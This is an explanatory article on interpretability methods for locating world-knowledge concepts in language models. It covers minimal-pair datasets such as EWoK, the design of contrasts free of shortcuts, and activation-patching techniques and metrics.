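# Using Minimal Pairs to Locate World-Knowledge Concepts Inside Language Models

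## What it means to locate a concept inside a language model

A language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to every possible next word of a text. Doing this well takes some knowledge of the world. For example, after "The piano is in front of Ali. Ali turns left. The piano is", a good model should assign a higher probability to "right" than to "left". Researchers in mechanistic interpretability study the model's internal computation and try to find which parts produce such preferences. One of their main tools is the minimal pair, which is two inputs that are identical except for one controlled change that reverses the correct answer. In the piano example, changing "Ali turns left" to "Ali turns right" makes "left" the correct answer.

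*Elements of World Knowledge (EWOK)* (Ivanova, Sathe and colleagues, 2024) uses the piano scene to illustrate a dataset of 4,374 test items, built on minimal pairs, that measures what language models know in 11 domains of everyday knowledge. Its discussion section briefly suggests a second use. Research on editing a model's knowledge had often dealt with encyclopedic facts, but controlled pairs might let researchers "identify and manipulate model circuits" that are "selectively responsible" for particular basic physical or social concepts. The paper did not run this experiment. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (Han, Andreas and colleagues, 2026) later ran a large version of it on 46 tasks and six models of 24 to 123 billion parameters, but studied whole domains of reasoning rather than single concepts. It adapted two of its social tasks from EWoK.

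"Concept", "circuit" and "responsible" each have more than one reading, and the reading decides which experiment to run.

### Facts and concepts

A fact, such as Paris being the capital of France, ties one particular subject to one particular answer, so a researcher can look for it by asking the model about France and observing what happens inside. A concept such as "left of" has to apply to a piano and Ali, to a bakery and a school, and to objects that are new to the model. The EWoK software can replace every object name with a made-up word such as "florp", and if a florp is to the left of Ali, Ali is still to its right. The same replacement would remove a fact about France, because the fact depends on the specific names.

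In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) define a concept as "a distinct, reusable unit of information or knowledge" that one can recognise across contexts. They add that a concept need not have a human name, since a network may organise its information in units for which people have no word. This complicates the EWoK proposal, in which a researcher picks an English word such as "left" or "boss" and then looks for that concept in the model, which may have no matching part.

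Locating a concept also takes more evidence than locating a fact. A component that reacts to one piano pair may be reacting to pianos rather than to "left". A researcher has to show the same effect with other objects, other people and other wordings before concluding that the component represents "left". If different components produce the effect in different sentences, the concept may not have a single location in the model.

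### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer first splits its input into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and looks up a list of numbers, a vector, for each one. These vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer contains an attention module and a feed-forward block, usually called an MLP (multi-layer perceptron). Both read the current vector, compute an update and add it back. The running total is the residual stream. If $h_{\ell}$ is the stream after layer $\ell$, then, leaving out some rescaling steps,

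$$h_{\ell} = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_{\ell}(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_{\ell}(h'_{\ell})$$

where $h'_{\ell}$ is the stream just after the attention module has written to it. The stream at any depth is therefore the initial vector plus everything that earlier parts have added. Because the contributions add up, researchers can take one of them out, or swap it for another, and let the rest of the computation run on.

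An attention module consists of several attention heads that work in parallel and move information between token positions. In the piano example, the model makes its prediction at the final "is", but the word "left" comes several tokens earlier, so at least one head has to move information from "left" to "is".

The MLP block works on each position separately. In its standard form it computes

$$\Delta h = W_2\,\sigma(W_1 h + b_1) + b_2$$

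Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the stream, using one row of $W_1$ as the weights, and applies the nonlinear function $\sigma$ to it. The result is the neuron's activation. The matching column of $W_2$ determines what the neuron adds to the stream when it is active. More generally, an activation is any value that the model computes for a particular input, whereas the weights stay the same across inputs. A component is any part of the model whose activation one can measure and change separately, such as a neuron, a head, or a layer's whole output.

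The model turns its last vector into one score, called a logit, for each token in its vocabulary, then converts the logits into probabilities. For a minimal pair, we use the logit difference, here the logit of "right" minus the logit of "left", because anything that raises both logits equally cancels out. If the difference is 4 when Ali turns left and −3 when Ali turns right, locating the concept means explaining that change of 7. Gradients help explain it by measuring how fast the logit difference changes as each activation changes. With a gradient of 0.5, raising an activation by 0.1 raises the difference by about 0.05. One backward pass through the model gives the gradients for all activations, but they are reliable only for small changes.

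### Circuits, strict and loose

One can draw a transformer's computation as a graph, with components as nodes and the flow of information between them as edges. In the strict sense, a circuit is a part of this graph. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024) defines a circuit as the smallest subgraph that is faithful to the model's behaviour on a given task.

The best-known example is *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), in which Wang and colleagues traced how GPT-2 small, an early language model, completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". They identified the attention heads involved and how these heads feed into one another. Their account also has to pass a test of minimality, which requires every node to make a large difference to the behaviour, at least after the researchers have knocked out some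 other set of nodes.

Many authors use "circuit" more loosely, for any set of components that score highly on a task. Han and colleagues describe their work as circuit analysis, but for each task they identify a set of MLP neurons, the top 0.1% by estimated importance. They do not trace connections between the neurons, and they leave out the attention heads that bring information to them. Such a set can still help show which parts of the model a concept depends on, but it provides much less information about how the model computes the answer.

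### What "responsible for" can mean

A component, or a set of them, can be responsible for a behaviour by being necessary, sufficient, or selective for it. Testing any of these involves ablation, which removes a component's contribution by setting its activation to zero, to its average, or to its value on the other member of the pair.

In *Bigram Subnetworks* (2025) necessity is all or nothing, so that ablating a necessary circuit removes the behaviour. Barez and colleagues turn the idea into a fraction. Let $M$ be the average score on the behaviour, for instance the logit difference, and $S$ the set of components under test. Then

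$$\text{Necessity} = 1 - \frac{M(S\ \text{ablated})}{M(\text{full model})} \qquad \text{Sufficiency} = \frac{M(\text{all except}\ S\ \text{ablated})}{M(\text{full model})}$$

If the full model's logit difference is 4 and ablating $S$ reduces it to 1, necessity is 0.75. If ablating everything except $S$ gives a difference of 3, sufficiency is also 0.75.

The two scores can disagree. Wang and colleagues use a toy case with two parallel chains of components, either of which can do the task alone. Each chain is sufficient but not necessary, so a researcher who ablates them one at a time would wrongly conclude that neither contributes. A component can also be necessary but not sufficient. For example, a head that carries the word "left" to the end of the sentence may be necessary, but it can't produce an answer without later components that compute how turning left affects the piano. Barez and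 colleagues report that a circuit is rarely small, necessary and sufficient at once, and that it typically explains 60–80% of the variance in behaviour.

The EWoK proposal depends most on selectivity, which compares the effect on the target behaviour with the effects on other behaviours. Components that help the model recognise names or parse sentences are necessary for the piano example, but they are also necessary for nearly everything else. The survey's measure, called specificity, divides the size of the ablation effect on the target behaviour by the summed sizes of the effects on the target and a set of controls. If ablating $S$ lowers the logit difference by 2 points on left/right pairs and by 0.5 on each of four control concepts, specificity is 2/(2 + 4 × 0.5), or 0.5. A set that affects all five equally would score 0.2. The score means little unless the controls are known, because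 separating "left" from "above" is much harder than separating it from arithmetic.

### Double dissociation

An ablation can hurt one task more than another simply because that task is harder. The 20 models that Ivanova and colleagues tested averaged 0.86 on social interactions and 0.62 on spatial relations, where guessing gives 0.5. General damage to a model could therefore reduce its spatial performance to chance while barely affecting its social performance, and the ablated components would wrongly appear to be specific to spatial relations.

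Neuropsychologists faced the same problem in patients with brain damage. In 1953 a surgeon removed much of the inner temporal lobes of a man known as H.M. to treat his epilepsy. Afterwards H.M. could repeat a short string of digits normally but formed almost no lasting new memories of events. The reason could simply be that lasting memory is easier to damage. But another patient, K.F., showed the opposite pattern. After damage to his left hemisphere, he could reliably repeat only one or two digits, yet his long-term learning was normal. Together the two cases form a double dissociation. Difficulty alone cannot explain them, because each ability was impaired in one patient and normal in the other.

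In a language model, a double dissociation means that ablating the "spatial" components harms spatial answers more than social ones, and ablating the "social" components does the reverse. Unlike neurologists, researchers can choose the lesion and undo it. A double dissociation shows that the two abilities do not depend on all the same components to the same degree. They may still share many components, so the result does not show that each ability has its own module.

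### Information a model holds and information it uses

Researchers can also look for a concept in the model's activations without an ablation, usually with a probe, a small classifier trained to predict some property of the input from those activations. If a probe can tell from layer 20 whether Ali turned left or right, the information is present at layer 20 in a form the probe can use, but the model itself may not use it. Yonatan Belinkov's review *Probing Classifiers* (2021) treats this disconnect between the probe and the original model as a main limitation of the method.

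A probe can recover information that a network doesn't use. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) shows this with a network small enough to check by hand. One hidden unit computes the sum of two inputs, i + j, so it holds 7 when the inputs are 3 and 4, but its weight to the output is zero. A probe on that unit would recover the sum every time, yet setting the unit to a million wouldn't change the output. A large model may also contain a lot of information that it doesn't use. If the word "left" is in the input, for example, some probe could probably find it in later layers, even if the model doesn't use it there.

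High accuracy can even come from the probe itself. John Hewitt and Percy Liang tested for this in 2019 with control tasks, in which each word type gets a random label that the probe can only memorise. *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) cites a later comparison by Elena Voita and Ivan Titov in which a probe reached 97.5% on the real task and 91.9% on the random one. (Hewitt and Liang call the gap between these accuracies "selectivity", which has nothing to do with selectivity among concepts.)

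Trained models also show a gap between containing information and using it. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) compares Chameleon-7B and BAGEL, two models that handle both images and text. Probes found the target information in both. In Chameleon-7B, intervening along one direction in activation space had an effect specific to spatial content. In BAGEL's understanding pathway, intervening along one direction or on 16 dimensions at once had no such effect. The paper attributes this to the information being entangled with the model's general capacity. A probe is therefore a quick way to decide where to look, but it doesn't establish whether the information it finds affects the model's output.

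### The order of work

An experiment like the one in the EWoK proposal starts by writing the pairs and checking that the model can answer them, because if the model cannot use a concept, there is no behaviour to explain. Han and colleagues kept only the pairs on which the model got both members right, and they required it to do so on at least 60% of the pairs in every task, where guessing would get both right 25% of the time.

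The next step is to score each component by estimating how much it contributes to the logit difference on those pairs. High-scoring components are only candidates. Comparing them across concepts or domains is a first test of selectivity, since a neuron that ranks near the top for "left", "boss" and long division is a poor candidate for any of them. Han and colleagues compared each task's top neurons with those of every other task.

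The evidence so far consists of estimates, so the last step is to intervene in the model. Han and colleagues replaced the activations of the top neurons for one task with their values from the alternative inputs, then measured how the model's accuracy changed on each of the other 45 tasks.

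## Writing minimal pairs that isolate a concept

An item in EWoK has two contexts and two target sentences, and each target fits only one of the contexts. The piano item looks like this:

| | T1: "The piano is right of Ali." | T2: "The piano is left of Ali." |
|---|---|---|
| C1: "The piano is in front of Ali. Ali turns left." | plausible | implausible |
| C2: "The piano is in front of Ali. Ali turns right." | implausible | plausible |

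Ivanova and colleagues call this a "minimal pairs-of-pairs" design, because the contexts form one pair and the targets another. A model that understands the scene should satisfy both

$$P(T_1\mid C_1) > P(T_1\mid C_2) \qquad\text{and}\qquad P(T_2\mid C_2) > P(T_2\mid C_1)$$

Each comparison keeps the target fixed and changes the context. Suppose a model ignores the context and always gives T1 a probability of 0.002 and T2 a probability of 0.001, because "right of" is more common than "left of" in its estimation. If we asked which target is more likely after C1, the model would pick T1 and appear to understand turning. EWoK instead compares the probability of T1 after C1 with its probability after C2. Both are 0.002, so the model gains nothing from the sentence's base probability. Length and rare words don't affect the comparison either, because they lower the target's probability equally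 in both contexts.

*COMPS* (2023), a dataset by Kanishka Misra, Julia Rayz and Allyson Ettinger, uses half of this design. It compares the probability of one property after two different nouns, for example "has a flat tail" after "a beaver" and after "a gorilla", so the property's base probability cancels here too. But COMPS has no second property that suits the gorilla better, so a model that assigned higher probabilities to everything after "beaver" would also pass. This matters even more for locating components, because computing a logit difference requires a competing answer. COMPS also tests something closer to a fact about a particular thing, such as beavers having flat tails, than to a reusable relation like "left of".

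### Domains, templates and fillers

Three of EWoK's 11 domains are social (interactions, relations and properties), three are physical (interactions, relations and dynamics), and two cover materials (dynamics and properties). The other three are spatial relations, quantitative properties and the properties of agents, such as what someone believes. Most concepts come with an opposite or another contrasting concept, as in help/hinder, friend/enemy and left/right. Ivanova and colleagues took the domains from cognitive science, and note that many of them appear to involve specialized mechanisms in the human brain.

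The software builds items in two stages. It first combines small units of meaning into templates, such as "The [object] is in front of [agent]. [Agent] turns left." It then fills the slots with particular agents, objects and locations. The slots have types and can carry further conditions. For example, an item about bouncing needs an object that can bounce. A question that Han and colleagues adapted from another benchmark, Newton, shows why such conditions are useful. The question is whether a clothes hamper or ice cream should go at the top when packing a backpack. The expected answer is ice cream, but nobody puts a clothes hamper in a backpack, so a model's answer is hard to interpret.

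The two contexts of an item can differ by an antonym ("turns left", "turns right"), by a negation that adds or removes "not", or by a variable swap, which keeps all the words but exchanges the participants ("Ali helps Wei", "Wei helps Ali"). The two targets can also differ by a variable swap, or by a concept swap, which replaces the concept itself, for example "boss" with "subordinate". In a search for model components, the two contexts serve as the original and alternative inputs, and the two targets are the competing answers.

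### How models scored

In the version published in 2025 in *Transactions of the Association for Computational Linguistics*, Ivanova and colleagues tested 20 open-weight models with 1.3 to 70 billion parameters. All of them did worse than people. They did best on social interactions and social properties, and worst on physical and spatial relations. In the first preprint, from 2024, the best model scored 0.80 and people scored 0.95.

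The models' scores depended heavily on how they were tested. Besides comparing probabilities, Ivanova and colleagues prompted the models to rate plausibility from 1 to 5, or to choose between two contexts by typing 1 or 2. Comparing probabilities gave better results in nearly all cases. Many models typed the same number for every item, and the scoring gave them 50% for this. Without that credit, Llama-3-70B, the best model on the rating task, dropped to 59%, and MPT-7B dropped to 2%. MPT-7B did about as well as Llama-3-70B under the other two methods, so its difficulty was evidently with the rating scale. A researcher who used its ratings to look for the concept "left" would have had almost no behaviour to work with.

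These scores describe models from 2024 or earlier, and the team deliberately left out closed models available only through an API. More recently, Han and colleagues tested six models on related material, and average accuracy ranged from 81% on physical reasoning to 85% on language. Only their tasks on beliefs and social relations derive from EWoK, so these results are not EWoK scores. They suggest, though, that models with at least 24 billion parameters can handle enough simple physical and social items to make the search worthwhile. Even so, seven of the nine physical tasks needed two solved examples at the start of every prompt because accuracy was too low without them.

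### What each contrast can find

Comparing the two inputs of a pair can reveal only what differs between them. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 2.0 whenever someone in the text turns, in any direction, and 0 otherwise. The neuron may be essential for working out where the piano ends up, but its activation is the same after "turns left" as after "turns right", so the difference is zero and the comparison misses it. A left/right pair can be used to find the components that distinguish left from right. Finding the components that respond equally to both directions requires a pair in which one input involves turning and the other doesn't.

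Some pairs cancel the knowledge they are supposed to test. Han and colleagues adapted a set of questions from PROST, a benchmark of physical common sense. One asks whether a bottle or a brick is easier to stack, and its alternative input changes only "easier" to "harder". The correct answer changes from brick to bottle, but the model needs the same knowledge about bricks and bottles in both cases. Components that combine the question word with the knowledge about stacking will still differ, so the pair has some use, but it is better suited to finding how a model handles the direction of a question. The Newton questions have the same structure, and so do three of the four logic tasks, which swap "Which is right?" for "Which is wrong?".

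A negation contrast has a similar problem. If the inputs are "Ali is Wei's friend" and "Ali is not Wei's friend", the search may well find components that process "not" and would do the same for "The box is not heavy". A researcher can check by running negation pairs about unrelated concepts, since components that score highly on all of them probably process negation rather than friendship. Adding "not" also makes one input longer, which causes problems discussed below. One of the language tasks avoids this by replacing "No journalists" with "The journalists".

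A variable swap rules out another possible explanation, that the model is responding only to which words appear. "Ali gives orders to Wei" and "Wei gives orders to Ali" contain the same words, so the model can't tell who the boss is without tracking who plays which role. But the components that do this may work equally well for teachers and students or for buyers and sellers. In that case, the swap has located a general mechanism for tracking roles rather than one specific to bosses.

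It therefore makes sense to use several contrasts for one concept. Suppose some components matter when "gives orders" becomes "gets orders" and when Ali and Wei change places, but matter little for teacher/student swaps and negation. Those components are much better candidates for "boss" than components found with any single contrast. This assumes that the model uses the same components in all these sentences, which may be false.

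### Turning an item into a next-token test

EWoK compares the probabilities of whole sentences, but most methods for locating components need one point in the text where two answers compete. Take this illustrative item:

- C1: "Ali gives orders to Wei."
- C2: "Ali gets orders from Wei."
- T1: "Ali is Wei's boss."
- T2: "Ali is Wei's subordinate."

The targets are identical up to the last word, so we can move "Ali is Wei's" into the prompt. The original input becomes "Ali gives orders to Wei. Ali is Wei's", and the correct next word is "boss". The alternative input becomes "Ali gets orders from Wei. Ali is Wei's", and the correct next word is "subordinate".

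This would not work if the targets were "Ali is Wei's boss" and "Wei is Ali's boss". They diverge at the first word, before anything has indicated that the sentence will be about bosses, so the model has no basis for preferring either name. Ending the prompt with "The boss is" and using the names as targets avoids this problem. But then the model also has to retrieve a name from the context, and the search is likely to find components that copy names, like the attention heads that Wang and colleagues found in GPT-2 small.

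Each answer should be one token, or the two answers should at least differ in their first token. "Boss" is usually a single token, but some models may split "subordinate" into "sub" and "ordinate". The test would then compare "boss" with "sub", which is also the start of "substitute" and "subcontractor". Replacing "subordinate" with "employee" may solve this, but it slightly changes the concept. When a split is unavoidable and both answers begin the same way, the shared beginning can go into the prompt. Han and colleagues have a task with invented nouns such as "utmesition", where the competing answers are the endings "ition" and "itions". Most tokenisers attach the space to the following word, so the prompt should end right after "Wei's", without a trailing space.

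**Token length.** The two inputs should have the same number of tokens, so that a researcher can compare activations position by position. "Ali gives orders to Wei" and "Ali gets orders from Wei" have five words each, and in most models the words that differ will be single tokens. Han and colleagues excluded every pair of unequal length. Equal length doesn't guarantee alignment, though. If "Ali" is one token and "Wei" is two, swapping the names leaves the total unchanged but moves "gives" from the second position to the third. A researcher comparing the second position would then be comparing "gives" with half of "Wei". The simplest remedy is to use only names with the same number of tokens.

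In the models discussed here, the activations at each token depend only on that token and earlier ones. The activations at "Ali", which comes before the first changed word, are therefore identical in the two inputs. Differences begin at "gives" and "gets", and by the final "Wei's" they must be large enough to change the answer. Han and colleagues scored neurons only at the final token of the prompt. This is a natural place to look for components that produce the answer, but it misses neurons that act at earlier tokens, such as "orders", and whose output reaches the final token through attention.

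The last thing to check is what has happened to the base probabilities. EWoK compares one target across two contexts, while the next-token test compares two answers within one context. "Boss" is a much commoner word than "subordinate", so the base rate that EWoK had removed is back. If $D(C)$ is the log-probability of "boss" minus that of "subordinate" after context $C$, which for single tokens equals the logit difference, then

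$$\underbrace{\log P(T_1|C_1) - \log P(T_1|C_2)}_{\text{first EWoK comparison}} + \underbrace{\log P(T_2|C_2) - \log P(T_2|C_1)}_{\text{second EWoK comparison}} = D(C_1) - D(C_2)$$

with $T_1$ and $T_2$ now standing for the two answer words. If an item passes both EWoK comparisons, both terms on the left are positive, so the logit difference must fall when we move from the original to the alternative input. It doesn't have to fall below zero. Suppose $D$ is 5 after "gives orders" and 1 after "gets orders". The model has clearly used the context, but it predicts "boss" both times, and the next-token test counts the second answer as an error.

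Conversely, a model can fail an EWoK comparison even though it predicts the right word in both contexts. Suppose C2 makes any talk of jobs more likely, and so makes both answers more probable than C1 does. Then "boss" could be more probable after C2 than after C1, which fails the first EWoK comparison. A model's EWoK score is therefore only a rough guide to how many usable next-token pairs the model will yield, and each model needs its own check.

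### What the both-correct filter discards

Han and colleagues' both-correct filter is much stricter than ordinary accuracy. A model that always predicts "boss" gets half of the inputs right but never both inputs in a pair. If a model is right on 80% of the inputs, its both-correct rate can be anywhere from 60%, when no pair has two errors, to 80%, when every pair with an error has two. The filter is therefore the main protection against base rates in a next-token test.

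At the threshold of 60%, up to 40% of a task's pairs can drop out, and the dropped pairs are unlikely to be a random sample. In some, the model lacks the concept, and the filter is meant to remove these. Others, like the pair with logit differences of 5 and 1, show a real effect of the concept that isn't strong enough to overcome the model's preference for a common word. Pairs with unusual wordings or rare objects will probably drop out more often than familiar ones. The remaining pairs are easy for this model, so the components that a search finds may be those that handle easy cases.

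Filtering also leaves different pairs for different models, and a task can pass for one model and fail for another. If the "boss" components lie in different layers of two models, part of the reason could be that the researcher tested the models on different sentences. Using only the pairs that all models solve would fix this, but the set would be smaller and even easier.

A more worrying problem is that the filter keeps any pair the model gets right, whatever the reason. Pairs that the model can solve with a shortcut will nearly always pass, while pairs that require the concept will sometimes fail, so filtering can raise the proportion of pairs that have a shortcut.

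### Shortcuts that remain

The piano item itself has a shortcut. When Ali turns left, the answer is "right", and when Ali turns right, the answer is "left", so a model could follow the rule "give the opposite of the direction in the text" without representing where the piano is. Such a model would pass both EWoK comparisons and the both-correct filter, and a search would find components that favour opposites.

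The remedy is to add pairs where the rule gives the wrong answer. If the piano starts *behind* Ali and Ali turns left, the piano ends up on Ali's left. (Someone who faces north with a piano to the south, and turns left to face west, has the piano on the left.) This gives four inputs:

| Piano starts | Ali turns | Piano is now on Ali's |
|---|---|---|
| in front | left | right |
| in front | right | left |
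| behind | left | left |
| behind | right | right |

A model that always gives the opposite direction gets only the first two right, and a model that repeats the direction gets only the last two right. Only a model that combines the starting position with the turn gets all four right. The same four inputs also provide a second type of minimal pair, in which Ali's turn stays the same and "in front of" changes to "behind".

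Association between words is a more common shortcut. In one of the social examples from Han and colleagues, Ali wins a competition and the answer is "joyful". In the alternative input, Ali loses and the answer is "sad". A component that detects only whether the text is cheerful could get both right. "Ali beat Wei. Ali feels" and "Wei beat Ali. Ali feels" would be a harder test, because the words are the same and the answer depends on who won. Ivanova and colleagues describe the difficulty of separating conceptual knowledge from "surface co-occurrence statistics" as a central problem in testing world models. The ranking of domains in their results is weak evidence of this shortcut, since association should help more with social interactions than with left and right, but spatial items may simply be harder.

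The physical tasks are the least minimal in the 46-task battery. In one buoyancy pair, Ravi drops "a hollow rubber duck into the bath tub water" in the original input and "a heavy iron chain into the deep swimming pool" in the alternative. Both inputs have eleven words, but six of them differ. Neurons that react to ducks, iron or swimming pools will all activate differently on the two inputs. Many of these differences should average out over 1,000 pairs because the objects change from pair to pair, but any feature that regularly goes with one answer will not. If most of the sinking objects are metal, the search may find "metal" instead of "sinks". In a tighter pair, Ravi would drop a hollow steel ball in one input and a solid steel ball in the other, both into the same bucket.

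COMPS can measure how much a model relies on coarse differences. Misra, Rayz and Ettinger paired each noun that has a property with several nouns that lack it, some chosen at random and others chosen for their similarity to the first. The 22 models they tested easily distinguished unrelated nouns but had more difficulty with related ones. The dataset also includes invented words. Given that a wug is a beaver, a model should predict that a wug has a flat tail. Models often did, but when the text also mentioned a second invented animal that was a gorilla, many did worse, and some fell below chance. Pairs with such a distractor are a good test for components found on simpler pairs, because a component that only reacts to the word "beaver" will react just as strongly when the question is about the gorilla.

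### Fillers and disputed labels

A researcher needs several sets of fillers to check that a component reacts to "left" and not to pianos. Ivanova and colleagues generated five versions of their dataset and reported each model's accuracy on each version and the average, so readers can see how much the scores vary. A researcher can find the top-scoring neurons on some versions and test them on the others. New fillers are not enough for words with several meanings. "Left" can also mean "departed" and "right" can mean "correct", so a neuron that reacts to the word "right" might score highly on piano items and on logic questions that ask which statement is right. Pairs with answers in another language would help, because few languages use one word for both meanings of "left".

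New fillers also reduce the risk that the items appeared in the model's training data. If they did, the search might locate the model's memory of a sentence instead of the concept. For this reason, EWoK's terms of use forbid posting its data as plain text online. Anyone who publishes the pairs alongside the components they were used to locate has to put the pairs in a protected file.

Finally, the label itself may be wrong or open to argument. In the EWoK preprint, people scored 0.95, which means they disagreed with the intended answers about one time in twenty, even on items designed to be simple. Some of this disagreement is inattention, but some items allow more than one reading. Suppose a bakery is north of Chao and Chao turns around. The bakery is still to the north, but a reader who thinks of north as "ahead" may say that it is now to the south. One of the logic examples from Han and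 colleagues is disputable for a different reason. Its premises are that every G is an L and every G is an H, and the expected conclusion is that some H is an L. This follows only if there is at least one G, which is assumed in Aristotle's logic but not in modern logic.

The both-correct filter handles such items badly. When a label is wrong, the filter discards the pair as a failure if the model is right, and keeps it if the model makes the same mistake as the person who wrote the label. The search then looks for the source of a wrong answer that was scored as correct. It is safer to collect human judgments on the final wording of each pair and remove any disputed pairs before running any model. This matters more now that language models write many of the stimuli. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the templates for seven of the physical tasks, and the researchers then checked them by hand.

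## Swapping activations between the two inputs of a pair

Activation patching tests whether a component contributes to the model's answer by copying its activation from one run of the model into another. Take the boss/subordinate pair, in which "gives orders to" in the original input becomes "gets orders from" in the alternative. The procedure has five steps:

1. Run the model on the original input, record the logit difference ("boss" minus "subordinate"), and store the activations.
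2. Run the model on the alternative input and record the logit difference again.
3. Start another run on the alternative input. When it reaches the chosen component at the chosen token, overwrite the activation there with the stored one.
4. Let the later layers compute as usual, and record the new logit difference.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for each component and token of interest.

If $D$ is the logit difference, the normalised effect of the swap is

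$$E = \frac{D_{\text{patched}} - D_{\text{alternative}}}{D_{\text{original}} - D_{\text{alternative}}}$$

Suppose $D$ is 3.0 on the original input, −2.0 on the alternative and 0.5 after the swap. Then $E$ is (0.5 + 2.0)/(3.0 + 2.0), or 0.5, so swapping this one activation moved the model halfway towards its original answer. A value of 0 means the swap left $D$ unchanged, and 1 means it restored the full preference for "boss". A negative value means the swap pushed the model further from the original answer.

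The ratio is unstable when the two inputs give similar logit differences. A pair with logit differences of 0.1 and −0.1 passes the filter that requires the model to answer both inputs correctly, but the gap between them is only 0.2, so a random shift of 0.1 counts as an effect of 0.5. Dividing the average change over all pairs by the average gap is safer than averaging the ratios.

Each swap requires a separate run of the model. For a model with 32 layers and a prompt of ten tokens, testing every layer's output at every token takes 320 runs per pair. If each layer has 11,000 neurons, testing every neuron at a single token takes 352,000 runs, so researchers often estimate the effects with gradients instead. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) recommends starting with large components, such as the whole residual stream at one layer, and then testing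 smaller ones where the large ones had an effect.

They also explain why a swap is more informative than setting an activation to zero. The activations for "The Colosseum is in" contain information about the landmark, the language and the kind of fact the sentence states, and zeroing removes all of it. Swapping in activations from "The Louvre is in" changes only the landmark. Swapping between "in the city of" and "in the country of" changes which attribute the model has to retrieve.

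### The two directions

The steps above copy original activations into the alternative run, which Heimersheim and Nanda call denoising. They call the reverse, copying alternative activations into the original run, noising. Denoising tests whether the component's original activation is sufficient to restore the original answer, while noising tests whether it is necessary for keeping that answer. Han and colleagues used noising when they replaced the top neurons' activations with their values from the alternative inputs.

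The two directions can give opposite results. Two words change in the boss pair, "gives" to "gets" and "to" to "from". Suppose one attention head carries information about the verb to the end of the prompt, another carries information about the preposition, and a later neuron reads both and favours "boss". The neuron might need only one of the two signals (an OR gate) or it might need both (an AND gate):

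| Swap | Either head is enough | Both heads are needed |
|---|---|---|
| One head, original into alternative (denoising) | "boss" returns | no change |
| One head, alternative into original (noising) | no change | "boss" is lost |

Denoising thus finds both heads in the OR case and neither in the AND case, and noising does the reverse. *PatchLens*, a 2026 introduction to these methods for non-experts, says that if the output does not change, the relevant information was encoded elsewhere. It is describing denoising, so this rule fails whenever the model needs two components together.

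In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) add a third case, in which the contributions add up and both noising and denoising find them. They propose running both searches and comparing the results. Connections that only noising finds belong to AND gates, those that only denoising finds belong to OR gates, and those that both find are additive. This works only if the two searches are equally strict, since otherwise some additive connections end up in the wrong group. In their experiments, OR gates typically linked several backup paths for the same function, while AND gates often joined paths with different functions. Most methods for finding circuits use only noising, so they tend to miss some of the backup paths.

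Both members of a minimal pair are ordinary sentences with a correct answer, so which one we call the original is arbitrary. Copying a head's activation from the "gives" run into the "gets" run is denoising if "gives" is the original, and noising if "gets" is. The same measurement can therefore show that the head is sufficient for "boss" and necessary for "subordinate". Similarly, components that form an OR gate for one answer form an AND gate for the other. It makes sense to run both directions on every pair and report them separately, because "sufficient" and "necessary" describe a component's role in one particular change of answer.

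### Noise in place of a second input

In 2022 Kevin Meng and colleagues studied how models recall facts, using a version of patching they called causal tracing. They added random noise to the vectors of the key words, such as "The Eiffel Tower", rather than using a second input. The noise stopped the model from answering "Paris". They then restored the original activations at different places and observed which ones brought the answer back. The results suggested that MLP layers in the early middle of the network retrieve the fact while the model processes the last token of the subject.

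*Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) repeated this experiment on GPT-2 XL with 145 pairs of prompts. It compared adding noise to the subject with replacing the subject with a similar one, such as the Eiffel Tower with the Colosseum. Noise produced a clear peak around layer 16 that was hardly visible with replacement. Across different settings, the peak was two to five times higher with noise.

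Zhang and Nanda's experiments on GPT-2 small suggest a reason. In the task where the model completes a sentence with "Mary", certain heads copy the correct name to the output. On normal sentences, these heads gave that name 58% of their attention on average. When Zhang and Nanda replaced one name with the other, the heads attended just as strongly to the name that was now correct. When they added noise instead, the heads gave 26% of their attention to one name and 21% to the other. Restoring an earlier group of heads that guides the copying brought back the full effect after replacement (1.04 on the normalised scale) but only about half of it after noise (0.49). The noise evidently disrupted the mechanism as well as removing information.

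A component's score under noise therefore depends partly on how well the rest of a damaged model can use it. Zhang and Nanda do not claim that the results from noise are illusory, and on some arithmetic tasks replacement gave the sharper peak. Noise also hides the fact that the subject is a landmark, whereas replacement changes only which landmark it is. Replacement is better for locating a concept such as "boss" because it removes the information the pair was written to test. Zhang and Nanda recommend noise only when there is no suitable replacement or the tokens can't be aligned.

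The causal tracing experiments also restored several neighbouring MLP layers at once. Zhang and Nanda compared this with restoring the layers one at a time and adding up the effects. In the setting that Meng and colleagues used, restoring 3, 5 and 10 layers together gave peaks 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times as high as the sums, and restoring single layers gave only a weak peak. A peak at layer 16 from joint restoration therefore reflects the combined effect of a group of layers, and layer 16 itself may contribute little.

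### Choosing a metric

The result also depends on how one measures the output. Probability is easy to understand, but it exaggerates some effects and hides others. If a component raises an answer's logit by 2, it multiplies the odds of that answer by about 7.4. The same increase takes an answer from 0.2% to about 1.5%, or from 30% to 76%.

Probability also can't fall below zero, which makes harmful components hard to find. GPT-2 small has two heads that lower the score of the correct name. After Zhang and Nanda replaced a name, the original answer had an average probability of only 0.03, so no swap could lower it by more than that. Probability missed one of the two heads, while the logit difference detected both. (Such heads complicate any estimate of how much of a behaviour a set of components explains, since a set that leaves them out can appear to recover more than the full performance.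 Heimersheim and Nanda call this an unsolved problem.)

Even the position of the effect can depend on the metric. In the experiment on facts, the total effect at the subject's last token was 4.33 times that at its middle tokens when measured by probability, but only 1.22 times when measured by logit difference. Logit difference therefore gives much weaker support for the claim that facts are retrieved at the last token.

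Accuracy has a different problem, because it depends only on whether a swap changes the answer. In the boss example, a swap that moves the logit difference from −2.0 to 0.5 changes the answer and counts as a success. Swapping another component might move it nearly as far, to −0.1, but this counts as a failure. Accuracy is more useful at the end of a study, for testing whether a complete set of components can do the task.

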